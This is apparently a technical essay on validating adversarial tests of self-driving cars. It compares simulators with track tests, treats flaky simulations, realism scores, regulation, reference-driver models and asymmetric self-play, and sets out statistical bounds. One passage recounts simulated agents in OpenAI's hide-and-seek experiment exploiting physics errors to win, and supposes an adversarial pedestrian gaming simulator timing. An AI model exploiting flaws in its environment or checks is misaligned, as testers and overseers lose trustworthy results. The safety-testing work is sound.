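| Kind of simulator | Do pedestrians react? | Does it simulate sensors? | Are millions of episodes affordable? |
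|---|---|---|---|
| Flat traffic (highway-env, SUMO) | By simple rules, if there are any | No | Usually, if the driving program is also fast |
| Three-dimensional (CARLA) | As well as their model allows | Yes | Only with many machines |
| Replayed traffic (Waymax, GPUDrive) | Only if a model replaces the recording | No camera images | Yes |
| Learned world model (Waymo's) | In ways learned from data | Yes, by generating the data | Probably not |

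### When two simulators disagree

Repeating a simple simulator's tests in a detailed one is one way to measure what the simple one misses. Sorokin and colleagues did this for 592 scenarios with two driving programs that also run on real research vehicles, Autoware Mini (a small version of the Autoware stack) and FrenetiX (a path planner). The two simulators gave the same pass-or-fail result in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX.

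Most of this agreement came from uneventful tests. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. Of the scenarios in which at least one reported a failure, both did in less than 8%. An average agreement rate is therefore a poor guide for finding failures.

The researchers also searched for failures in each simulator separately. In the pedestrian scenario, a failure meant that the car was still moving when it came within a metre of the pedestrian. In three hours, the search in the simple simulator ran 663 tests on average and found 17 failures that were confirmed in CARLA. The search in CARLA ran only 360 tests but found 76 failures. In the scenario where another car cut in ahead, the search in the simple simulator found no confirmed failures, while the search in CARLA found 129.

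SimFusion compromises between the two simulators by predicting whether they will agree on a test and using the detailed one, CARLA, if they probably won't. It found 247 failures in the pedestrian scenario. But when the researchers used CARLA to repeat a sample of the tests that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% failed. The experiment treated CARLA's results as correct, so it shows how much the choice of simulator matters, but it doesn't measure how well either one predicts what happens on the road.

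### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues compared simulation with tests of a full-size car. They used the LGSVL simulator and a detailed digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. In their scenario, a car running Apollo software turns right at a junction while a pedestrian walks into the road, hesitates and then continues. A search varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping, and how long they hesitated. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres, which leaves about 0.4 metres in front of the bumper. About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe.

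The researchers chose seven of these tests and repeated them with a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a moving platform. The two tests that had been unsafe in simulation were unsafe in five of eight runs on the track, including one collision. The three that had been only marginally safe in simulation were unsafe in one of ten runs, and the two that had been clearly safe were safe in all five.

The simulator was therefore useful for choosing which tests to run on the track, but the evidence for its accuracy is thin. Five out of eight would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 90%, even if the eight runs were independent. The search had also found another group of failures, in which pedestrians set off late, but the track equipment could not easily reproduce these failures.

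Individual runs varied a lot. In one marginal test, the simulated car came no closer than 4.8 metres to the pedestrian, while the closest distance on the track ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Someone had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, so part of this variation came from the test equipment.

To separate the causes, Fremont and colleagues measured what happened in four track runs and then re-simulated each run five times. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst deviation between two paths and counts one metre or one second as 1. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 on average, and the repeated simulations differed from each other by 1 to 4.

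These deviations are too large for the guarantee that Qin and colleagues proved, because it covers only attacks that break the safety rule by more than the two systems differ. The two unsafe simulations broke the 2.5-metre rule by only 0.27 and 0.59 metres, and even the clearly safe ones satisfied it by a margin of at most 3.5 metres. Most of the results still carried over, but the simulation alone could not have shown that they would.

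The track runs also showed why the car failed. Before the collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, it kept switching between yielding and trying to go first. In the fifth, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. An adversarial pedestrian could try to cause these planning and prediction errors just by hesitating, which makes them more like the weaknesses found in games than most camera errors are.

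Such evidence takes a lot of work to collect. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day to complete about 25 runs, which is too slow for an adversary to learn by trial and error.

### Small cars and their digital copies

A model car makes real tests much cheaper. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a one-sixteenth-scale car on an empty 11-metre track, and a digital copy of both. Three kinds of neural network steered using camera images. The researchers trained one version of each network on the real track and another in the simulator.

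They first disturbed the camera images with effects such as blur, fog and changes in brightness. The car left the track without recovering in 191 of 285 real runs and 152 of 285 simulated ones. They then tried a deliberate attack, which adds a faint pattern to every camera image to push the steering to one side. The attack made the car leave the track in 32 of 36 simulated runs but only 22 of 36 real ones, and no attack did more harm in reality than in simulation.

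Stocco and colleagues suggest that real images vary more, which makes them harder to manipulate precisely. The networks may also explain part of the difference, since the real and simulated versions were trained on different images. The researchers conclude that developers can test attacks like this one in simulation alone, because the simulator did not miss any. That conclusion does not extend to an adversarial pedestrian, who is still in the road even when camera noise would spoil a faint pattern.

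Lambertenghi and colleagues made a more detailed comparison in 2025, again with a model car but now with obstacles. One driving program was a single network that steered by camera. The other had separate parts for perception, planning and control, and detected obstacles by lidar. The researchers tested both in simulation, in real driving and in mixed reality, in which a real car drives while a computer inserts virtual objects into its sensor data. The table shows how many runs failed.

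| Program and course | Pure simulation | Mixed reality | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera program, difficult obstacles | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar program, same course | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera program, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The same simulator produced false alarms for one program and false confidence for the other. For the camera program, it was too harsh or too lenient depending on the room, so researchers can't correct its results by assuming that it always errs in the same direction.

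Perception caused the lidar program's failures. When the researchers gave it the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs in both simulation and reality. In many of the adversarial tests described earlier, the victims received true positions, which removes the main source of error here. Putting a real car in a fully simulated scene helped much less than mixed reality did. The camera program still failed all five runs on the difficult course, and the lidar program failed two of eight.

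The numbers are small, and the test used a small car and obstacles that did not move. The camera program had also been trained only on real images, not simulated ones, which may explain the five false alarms. Training a program on both kinds of image might narrow the gap.

Comparisons that involve pedestrians are still rare. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 105 dealt with perception, but only 12 with the realism of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. They also warn that making one part of a simulator more realistic does not show that its test results will match reality.

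### Identical tests with different results

A simulator can also give different results when the same scenario is repeated. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 CARLA scenarios ten times each without changing anything. They used TransFuser++, a strong driving program, and counted its collisions and other violations. The counts differed between runs in 96 scenarios (43.6%), and 46 of these had three or more different outcomes.

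In one scenario, another car cuts in from the right on the car driven by TransFuser++. In some runs, the other car pulls ahead before cutting in and causes a severe collision that ends the test. In others, it cuts in while still behind, the collision is milder, and TransFuser++ recovers and finishes the route. A tester who ran the scenario only once could report either result.

In 217 of the 220 scenarios, the runs first differed within the first three sets of sensor readings, and small differences then grew as the cars reacted to each other. Simulators do many calculations in parallel, and the order in which these finish can vary from run to run. MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, was much more consistent, with different outcomes in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios. But it ran a different driving program in easier traffic, so the simulator alone may not explain the improvement. The CARLA tests used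 version 0.9.15, which is built on Unreal Engine 4. Version 0.10 moved to Unreal Engine 5, so the rate could be different there.

The problem occurs with more than one driving program. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) covers five combinations of simulator and driving program, using CARLA and BeamNG, another three-dimensional simulator. The share of tests that passed in some runs and failed in others ranged from 1% to 74%, depending on the combination and the safety requirement. Some failures were plausible, as when a car hit a bicycle that it had avoided in an earlier run, but others were implausible. In one rerun, a car left the road for no apparent reason, crossed a car park and crashed into a building.

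Such variation can hide a fault. If a car fails a test 20% of the time, a single run misses the fault four times in five, and ten runs all miss it about 11% of the time. The variation can also make an attack look successful when it isn't. If a simulator glitch causes a crash in one episode in a thousand, a search over 100,000 episodes would produce about 100 crashes even if the adversary had no effect. To show that the adversary caused the crashes, a tester has to repeat each apparent success and run the same scenes without the attack.

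Real systems also vary between runs, so a perfectly repeatable simulator would be unrealistic. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a mobile robot in which communication delays and changes in computing time can make the same test pass in one run and fail in another. Ideally, a simulator would include such variation on purpose and let the tester control it. Variation that comes from the order of calculations on one computer is not evidence of how often a real car would fail.

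### Why ordinary realism is not enough

Several research groups are trying to make simulated road users more realistic. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, compares their models. Each model receives a map and about one second of recorded traffic, then generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The scoring compares these versions with what happened.

The scoring method handles one feature at a time, such as a road user's speed or their distance from the nearest object. It sorts the 32 simulated values into a histogram and finds the probability it assigns to the recorded value. If the recorded pedestrian walked at 1.4 metres per second and half of the simulated speeds fall in the same narrow range, that probability is about 0.5. The final score is a weighted average over the features, which also include collisions and leaving the road.

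This rewards a model for reproducing the whole range of normal behaviour, which is useful for testing a car in normal traffic. But an average over normal traffic gives almost no weight to rare situations. Let p(s) be the share of time that ordinary traffic spends in situation s, q(s) the share under attack, and e(s) the simulator's error in that situation. Then

ordinary error = Σ p(s) · e(s)

error under attack = Σ q(s) · e(s).

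Suppose a simulator is right about everything except what happens when a pedestrian turns back in front of a moving car, which it always gets wrong. Such moments make up only 0.01% of the recorded time, so the simulator is ordinarily wrong 0.01% of the time, too little to show up in any realism score. But if an adversary learned to spend half its time turning back in front of cars, the simulator would be wrong 50% of the time.

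An adversary is likely to do something like this, because it is rewarded when the car performs badly, and cars tend to perform badly in situations that are rare in their training data. The same situations are rare in the data used to build the simulator. The car and the simulator are therefore likely to be unreliable in the same situations, and an error in either could cause a crash there.

Training can also make an adversary exploit the simulator itself. In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, simulated agents learned to use errors in the physics to push ramps out of the playing area, which helped them win, though nobody had told them to look for errors. An adversarial pedestrian could similarly exploit the simulator's timing. CARLA normally updates its world 20 times a second, and a car at 50 km/h moves 0.7 metres between updates. Sorokin and colleagues used steps of 0.15 seconds in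 some of their tests, during which such a car moves 2.1 metres. The adversary might learn to step out just after an update, with a precision no person has, and so gain a little extra time before the car can respond.

Repeating the attack in a second simulator would expose many tricks of this kind. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes combining results from several simulators during the search, to avoid refining failures that exist in only one of them. Agreement between simulators is still weaker evidence than a track test, because they may share a mistake. For example, if both let a pedestrian reverse direction instantly, an attack that no human could carry out could succeed in both.

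### What regulators ask of simulation evidence

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping and took effect in 2021, allows manufacturers to use simulation, especially for scenarios that are hard to create on a track or in real driving. Manufacturers must show that the simulation tool is valid for the scenario being tested and that its results correlate with physical tests.

The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, goes into more detail. It requires a credibility assessment of the whole chain of simulation tools, based on five properties:

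- **Capability:** what the simulation can do, and the risks of relying on it.
- **Accuracy:** how well it reproduces measured data.
- **Correctness:** whether its data and algorithms are sound.
- **Usability:** whether the people who run it have suitable training and procedures.
- **Fitness for purpose:** whether it suits the particular vehicle and its intended conditions of use.

The manufacturer also has to document the simulation's assumptions and known limits and find out which inputs affect the results most. UN guidelines on testing automated vehicles use the same five properties. Simulation remains one of the three sources of evidence in the global rules of June 2026.

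By these standards, a simulator's accuracy and fitness for purpose depend on the situations in which the manufacturer uses it, so a good overall realism score would not make it credible for adversarial tests. A simulator that reproduces ordinary braking well may have no validation for a pedestrian who hesitates, turns back and steps out again. Before using such a test as evidence, a manufacturer would need physical measurements of how the car responds to similar movements. Fremont and colleagues collected measurements of this kind, but only for one junction, one version of the software and a dummy that could move only in a straight line.

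## What would a convincing test need?

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a pedestrian can make a particular self-driving car collide or stall at a crossing without traffic lights. The tester trains a pedestrian agent to cause those two failures and counts how often it succeeds. That count means little unless the test also rules out other explanations for it.

### A precise claim

To be testable, a claim that a car is safe around hostile pedestrians must specify the software version, the crossing, the conditions, the attacker and what counts as a failure. For example, the claim could be that at a given crossing in daylight, a pedestrian who moves no faster than 3 metres per second and has had 50 practice encounters cannot cause an avoidable collision in more than 1% of attempts with a car running a given software version at up to 30 km/h. Without these details, a manufacturer could present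 good results from one quiet crossing as evidence about a whole city, and a critic could do the same with one bad result.

Collisions and stalls need separate claims, because a car can reduce collisions by yielding more often, which can make it stall more. Any safe car stops for a person standing in front of it, so counting those stops as stalls would show only that the car avoids hitting people. The tester could instead count a stall when the car waits at least ten seconds longer than a competent driver would, for instance because someone on the kerb keeps leaning towards the road.

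### The car, the attacker and the street

The victim should be the complete driving stack, since other parts of the car may correct one network's error. The simulation also has to include the stack's delays. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes Waymo's simulator, which makes each software module take as long as it does on the road in all but the slowest 5% of cases. Without such delays, the simulated car could react faster than the real one, and the tester might wrongly conclude that an attack does not work.

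The attacker needs human limits on speed, reaction time and vision. Practice is harder to limit, because a person can copy an attack that took a computer far more practice to find. People did this with the cyclic attack on KataGo. The tester should therefore report how much practice the attacker needed and how often the attack works when a simulated person copies it with human errors in timing. If success falls from 60% to 2% when the timing is off by a fifth of a second (invented figures), the fault is real but few people could exploit it.

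The agent also needs a reason to avoid injury. Suppose it earns 1 point for each second of delay it causes and loses h points if the car hits it. It will accept a probability p of being hit in return for a 30-second delay only if

30 > p · h.

The agent accepts a risk of up to 5% with h = 600, but only up to 0.1% with h = 30,000. Nobody knows which value of h is right for real attackers, so the tester should report results for several.

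A convincing test also needs other road users who react. A car that brakes hard for the attacker may be hit by the car behind, but a test on an empty street would miss this. Waymo's tests do not estimate this risk because, as Kusano and colleagues explain, that would require estimating how likely other road users are to behave in various ways. The test should include crowds too. Waymo found that scenes with more than 20 pedestrians in ten seconds were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in suburban Chandler, Arizona, so it added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a group into the car's path. A test with one pedestrian on an empty pavement would not show whether the car has difficulty picking the attacker out of a crowd.

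Finally, the tester needs controls like those in the robot games: a pedestrian who moves at random within the same limits, and one who stands still at the kerb. If the trained agent stalls the car in 45% of encounters and the motionless pedestrian does so in 40% (again, invented figures), the car's reluctance to pass anyone near the kerb explains most of the stalls. That is a serious fault, perhaps more so because exploiting it takes no skill, but the tester would be wrong to credit those stalls to the agent's training.

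### Which collisions could the car have avoided?

A car travelling at 30 km/h covers 8.33 metres per second. If it starts to brake after half a second and slows by 7 metres per second squared, it needs

8.33 × 0.5 + 8.33² / (2 × 7) = 4.17 + 4.96 ≈ 9.1 metres

to stop. If a pedestrian steps into its path 8 metres ahead, the car will still be moving at about 14 km/h when it reaches them. The collision therefore proves nothing about a driving policy that can only brake. Swerving would hardly help. Without braking, the car would reach the pedestrian in 0.96 seconds, and it spends the first half second reacting. In the remaining time, a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared would move it only about half a metre.

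Even when a collision is unavoidable, the speed at impact shows how well the car braked, so a tester who discarded every such collision would lose this information. A car that hits the pedestrian at 14 km/h braked as early and as hard as possible, whereas one that hits them at 25 km/h braked late or weakly.

The calculation also treats the car's initial speed as fixed. At 25 km/h, the same car could stop in 6.9 metres and would not reach the pedestrian. A competent driver might have slowed to that speed before anyone stepped out, perhaps because of a parked van or children on the pavement.

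A real collision shows how much this matters. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, she crossed quickly between stopped vehicles. The car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25-mph zone, about 12 metres past the end of a 15-mph zone. According to Waymo's *A Commitment to Transparency and Road Safety* (2026), the car braked to under 6 mph before contact. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* quotes Waymo's claim that, in its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

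That comparison favours the car, but it seems to start both drivers at 17 mph. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, which a careful driver might have taken as reasons to go slower. By a rough calculation, a car that reacted and braked in the same way from 15 mph would probably have stopped before it reached the girl. Steady braking over a given distance takes the same amount off the square of a car's speed, whatever speed it starts at. Here that amount was at least 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than 15² = 225.

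This does not show that the car was driving carelessly. It was well under the speed limit, and the NTSB had not determined a cause when it published these findings in March. But the collision may have been impossible to avoid once the girl appeared and easy to avoid a few seconds earlier. The designers of a test therefore have to specify when they start judging the car's behaviour. If they start when the pedestrian steps out, they will excuse a car that approaches every crossing too fast.

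### Comparing the car with a reference driver

One way to judge whether a collision was avoidable is to put a model of a competent human driver in the same situation. Waymo's older model, NIEON, represents a sober driver who watches the conflict develop. To pass Waymo's tests, the car must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than NIEON in each group of scenarios. NIEON reacts faster in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists than in those with vehicles, which makes the standard stricter. Waymo also simulates NIEON braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and counts only the best result, although a human driver would have to choose without knowing how each would turn out.

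This is a high standard in some respects. Kusano and colleagues point out that no real driver performs at NIEON's level, because everyone looks away from the road sometimes. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) applied NIEON to simulations of fatal crashes. In the 16 conflicts that Waymo's system entered, NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% and Waymo's system reduced it by 93%.

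In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model called ReD (Reference Driver), which can brake, swerve or do both and can revise its plan as the situation changes. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. ReD maintains a range of predictions about what the other vehicle will do, and at first it gives more weight to those in which that vehicle obeys the rules. When its current plan starts to look bad, for instance because a collision has become likely, it accumulates a quantity called surprise. It makes a completely new plan only when the total passes a threshold, which reproduces the delay in human reactions. When a car close ahead brakes suddenly, ReD takes about one second to respond.

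In the earlier calculation, the automated car reacts in half a second and needs 9.1 metres to stop. A human driver who takes one second to react would need 13.3 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 11 metres ahead, the automated car should stop in time, but the human driver would hit the pedestrian at about 20 km/h. If the automated car also hits the pedestrian, it has done no worse than a person, even though it could have avoided the collision.

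ReD is meant to fail where people fail. In one scenario, an oncoming car cuts across the driver's lane at an angle that leaves no obvious way out. ReD collided in 82.3% of runs, and most people in a driving simulator collided too. When the researchers had ReD evaluate ten times as many plans, it still collided in 51.6% of runs. A version with no uncertainty about where the other car was heading avoided every collision, but its early swerve could have caused one if the other car had turned back into its own lane. This is a good argument for using a model driver, because a geometric check made afterwards would find an escape route but would not show whether a sensible driver would have taken it.

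ReD isn't yet suitable for testing cars with hostile pedestrians. Schumann and colleagues compared it with human drivers only in three kinds of conflict between vehicles. They say it still lacks thresholds for noticing sideways movement, such as a pedestrian stepping into the street, and it assumes that other road users do not react to the driver, whereas an adversarial pedestrian constantly does. A tester would first have to compare ReD with human drivers approaching pedestrians. Academic researchers could do this work, because Waymo has released research code under a non-commercial licence. Their involvement would be useful because Waymo currently measures its cars against a standard it helped to create.

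Regulators have not settled on one method. A proposed amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which would explain the new UN rules, says that manufacturers should explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver, and that no single approach is presumed better.

### Making the adversary solve its own scenario

Another remedy builds avoidability into the search. In 2024, researchers at the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto described a method called asymmetric self-play. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues, in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, train two policies, a teacher and a student. The teacher controls some of the vehicles and tries to make the student's vehicles collide. It then has to drive the student's vehicles through the same scenario without a collision. In simplified form, its reward is

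R = student's collisions − teacher's collisions + β · realism,

where realism measures how closely the traffic resembles recorded driving and β sets its weight. If we ignore realism, a scenario in which only the student crashes earns 1. One in which both crash earns 1 − 1 = 0, so the teacher gains nothing from an unavoidable collision.

The teacher could cheat by attacking the student harder than it attacks itself. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues record the hostile vehicles' actions in one run and replay them in the other. In the crossing test, a second driver would take the car's place and face the same pedestrian movements.

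The researchers also trained a student without the solvability term. It collided in 2.1% of dangerous motorway scenarios, compared with 8.8% for the student trained with the full method. But it had become overcautious. In ordinary traffic it made needless evasive manoeuvres and collided in 1.75% of cases, while the other student never collided. Training on impossible scenarios can therefore make a driver look better in dangerous situations while making it worse in ordinary traffic.

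If the teacher gets through a scenario, at least one way out existed. But the teacher knows everyone's true position and has no human reaction delay, so its success does not show that a person would have found the way out, or that a car with imperfect sensors could have. If the teacher fails, a better driver might still have succeeded. The reward encourages solvable scenarios but does not guarantee them, so a tester has to check each failure before reporting it. Replaying a scenario with an adversarial pedestrian adds another problem, because the recorded pedestrian cannot respond to the second driver. A scenario that is easy to solve against the recording may be impossible against the live agent, so the tester should try both.

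A good test would use both remedies because they measure different things. If the reference driver avoids a collision and the car does not, the car falls below the human standard. If only the teacher avoids it, as it might when the pedestrian steps out 11 metres ahead, the car meets that standard but its developers may be able to improve it. We could not yet conclude much about hostile pedestrians from these results, since Zhang and colleagues did not test their method on them either.

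### From a cheap simulator to a test track

Training an agent takes too many encounters to do all of it in a detailed simulator. The tester can search for failures in a fast one, replay them in a simulator with cameras and lidar, and take some of the survivors to a track. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Stage | Encounters tested | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fast simulator, true positions | 100,000 | 500, of which 200 were avoidable |
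| Detailed simulator, simulated sensors | The 200 avoidable collisions | 60 |
| Track, with a dummy | 20 of those 60, chosen at random | 8 |

The tester should report that 30% of the avoidable collisions (60 of 200) still happened after the first move, and that 40% of the sample (eight of 20) still happened after the second. The track results suggest that about 24 of the 60 would happen with a real car, so reporting only the 200 would exaggerate the danger and reporting only the eight would understate it.

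An attack can also seem to disappear because of how the tester replays it. If the car brakes a fifth of a second earlier in the detailed simulator, a recorded pedestrian may step out at the wrong moment, while a live agent could adjust. The tester should therefore replay the recorded movements and also let the agent react. Otherwise, they may conclude that the car is safe when the attack failed only because the timing changed slightly.

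Waymo's procedure shows that the last stage is practical. Before Waymo starts driverless operations in a new area, it repeats about 70 simulated scenarios on a track with the same software. The track tests use soft mannequins, so a test can continue after the car hits one. Waymo accepts the simulation if it produces at least as many collisions as the track and if the simulated car is usually level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment. These checks guard against a simulator that makes the car look safer than it is.

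However, a staged search can find only failures that occur in its first stage. Suppose the car loses track of a pedestrian who pauses beside a parked van. The fast simulator gives the car everyone's true position, so the car never makes this mistake there and the search never tries the attack in the detailed simulator.

To estimate how much the search has missed, the tester can rerun a random sample of the encounters that the car passed. In the invented example, the car passed 99,500. If the tester reran 1,000 of these in the detailed simulator and found ten avoidable collisions, that would suggest about 995 among all the passed encounters, compared with the 60 that the staged search found. This check covers only situations that the agent produced in the fast simulator. An agent that can exploit the car's sensors will behave differently, so the tester should also train some agents in the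 detailed simulator from the start.

### What can a test without failures prove?

Suppose the car meets n randomly chosen pedestrians and hits none of them. If its true failure rate is p and the encounters are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

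When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 encounters without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If it were higher, the probability of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95%.

Fatal crashes are so rare that a manufacturer would need to drive about 288 million miles without one to show, with 95% confidence, that its car does better than the US rate, which Chen and colleagues calculated as one per 96 million miles. The test encounters must also represent ordinary driving. Waymo does not weight its scenarios by how often they happen on the road, so Kusano and colleagues do not use the results to estimate a crash rate.

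The bound describes an average over random pedestrians, but an adversary chooses what to do. Suppose the car fails only when a pedestrian pauses for a certain time at a certain distance, and one random pedestrian in 100,000 does this. A test with 1,000 random pedestrians would have a 99% chance of finding no failure. The 0.3% bound would be correct, yet an adversary who had learned where and how long to pause could make the car fail every time.

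If a trained agent runs 1,000 times without a collision, the resulting bound applies only to that agent. To learn about the training method, the tester has to count each complete training run as one trial. If 20 agents start from different random networks and none learns to beat the car, the chance that another agent trained in the same way would succeed is below about 14%, with 95% confidence. (The approximation 3/n gives 15%.) This result is much weaker than a reader might expect from thousands of harmless encounters, and it does not cover agents that use a different method or train for longer.

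Varying the adversaries' starting points also helps. Chen and colleagues trained several adversaries from different random networks because each might settle on a different weakness, then grouped the adversaries by the situations they produced.

The tester has to train new adversarial agents after each fix, as with the defended Go programs. Zhang and colleagues saw that the success of the attacker (the teacher) depends on whether the driver (the student) is still learning. While both trained, the teacher's success stayed about level even though the student kept improving. When they froze the student, the teacher kept finding more scenarios that the student failed.

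Suppose, using invented figures, that the first pedestrian agent caused avoidable collisions in 12% of encounters and the fix reduced this to 0.2%. If a new agent then causes them in 9%, the car has mostly learned to resist the first agent. But the amount of training also matters. If the first agent needed 100,000 practice encounters and the new one needed 5 million, the fix has multiplied the training required to find an attack by fifty, which is real progress even though the car is still vulnerable.
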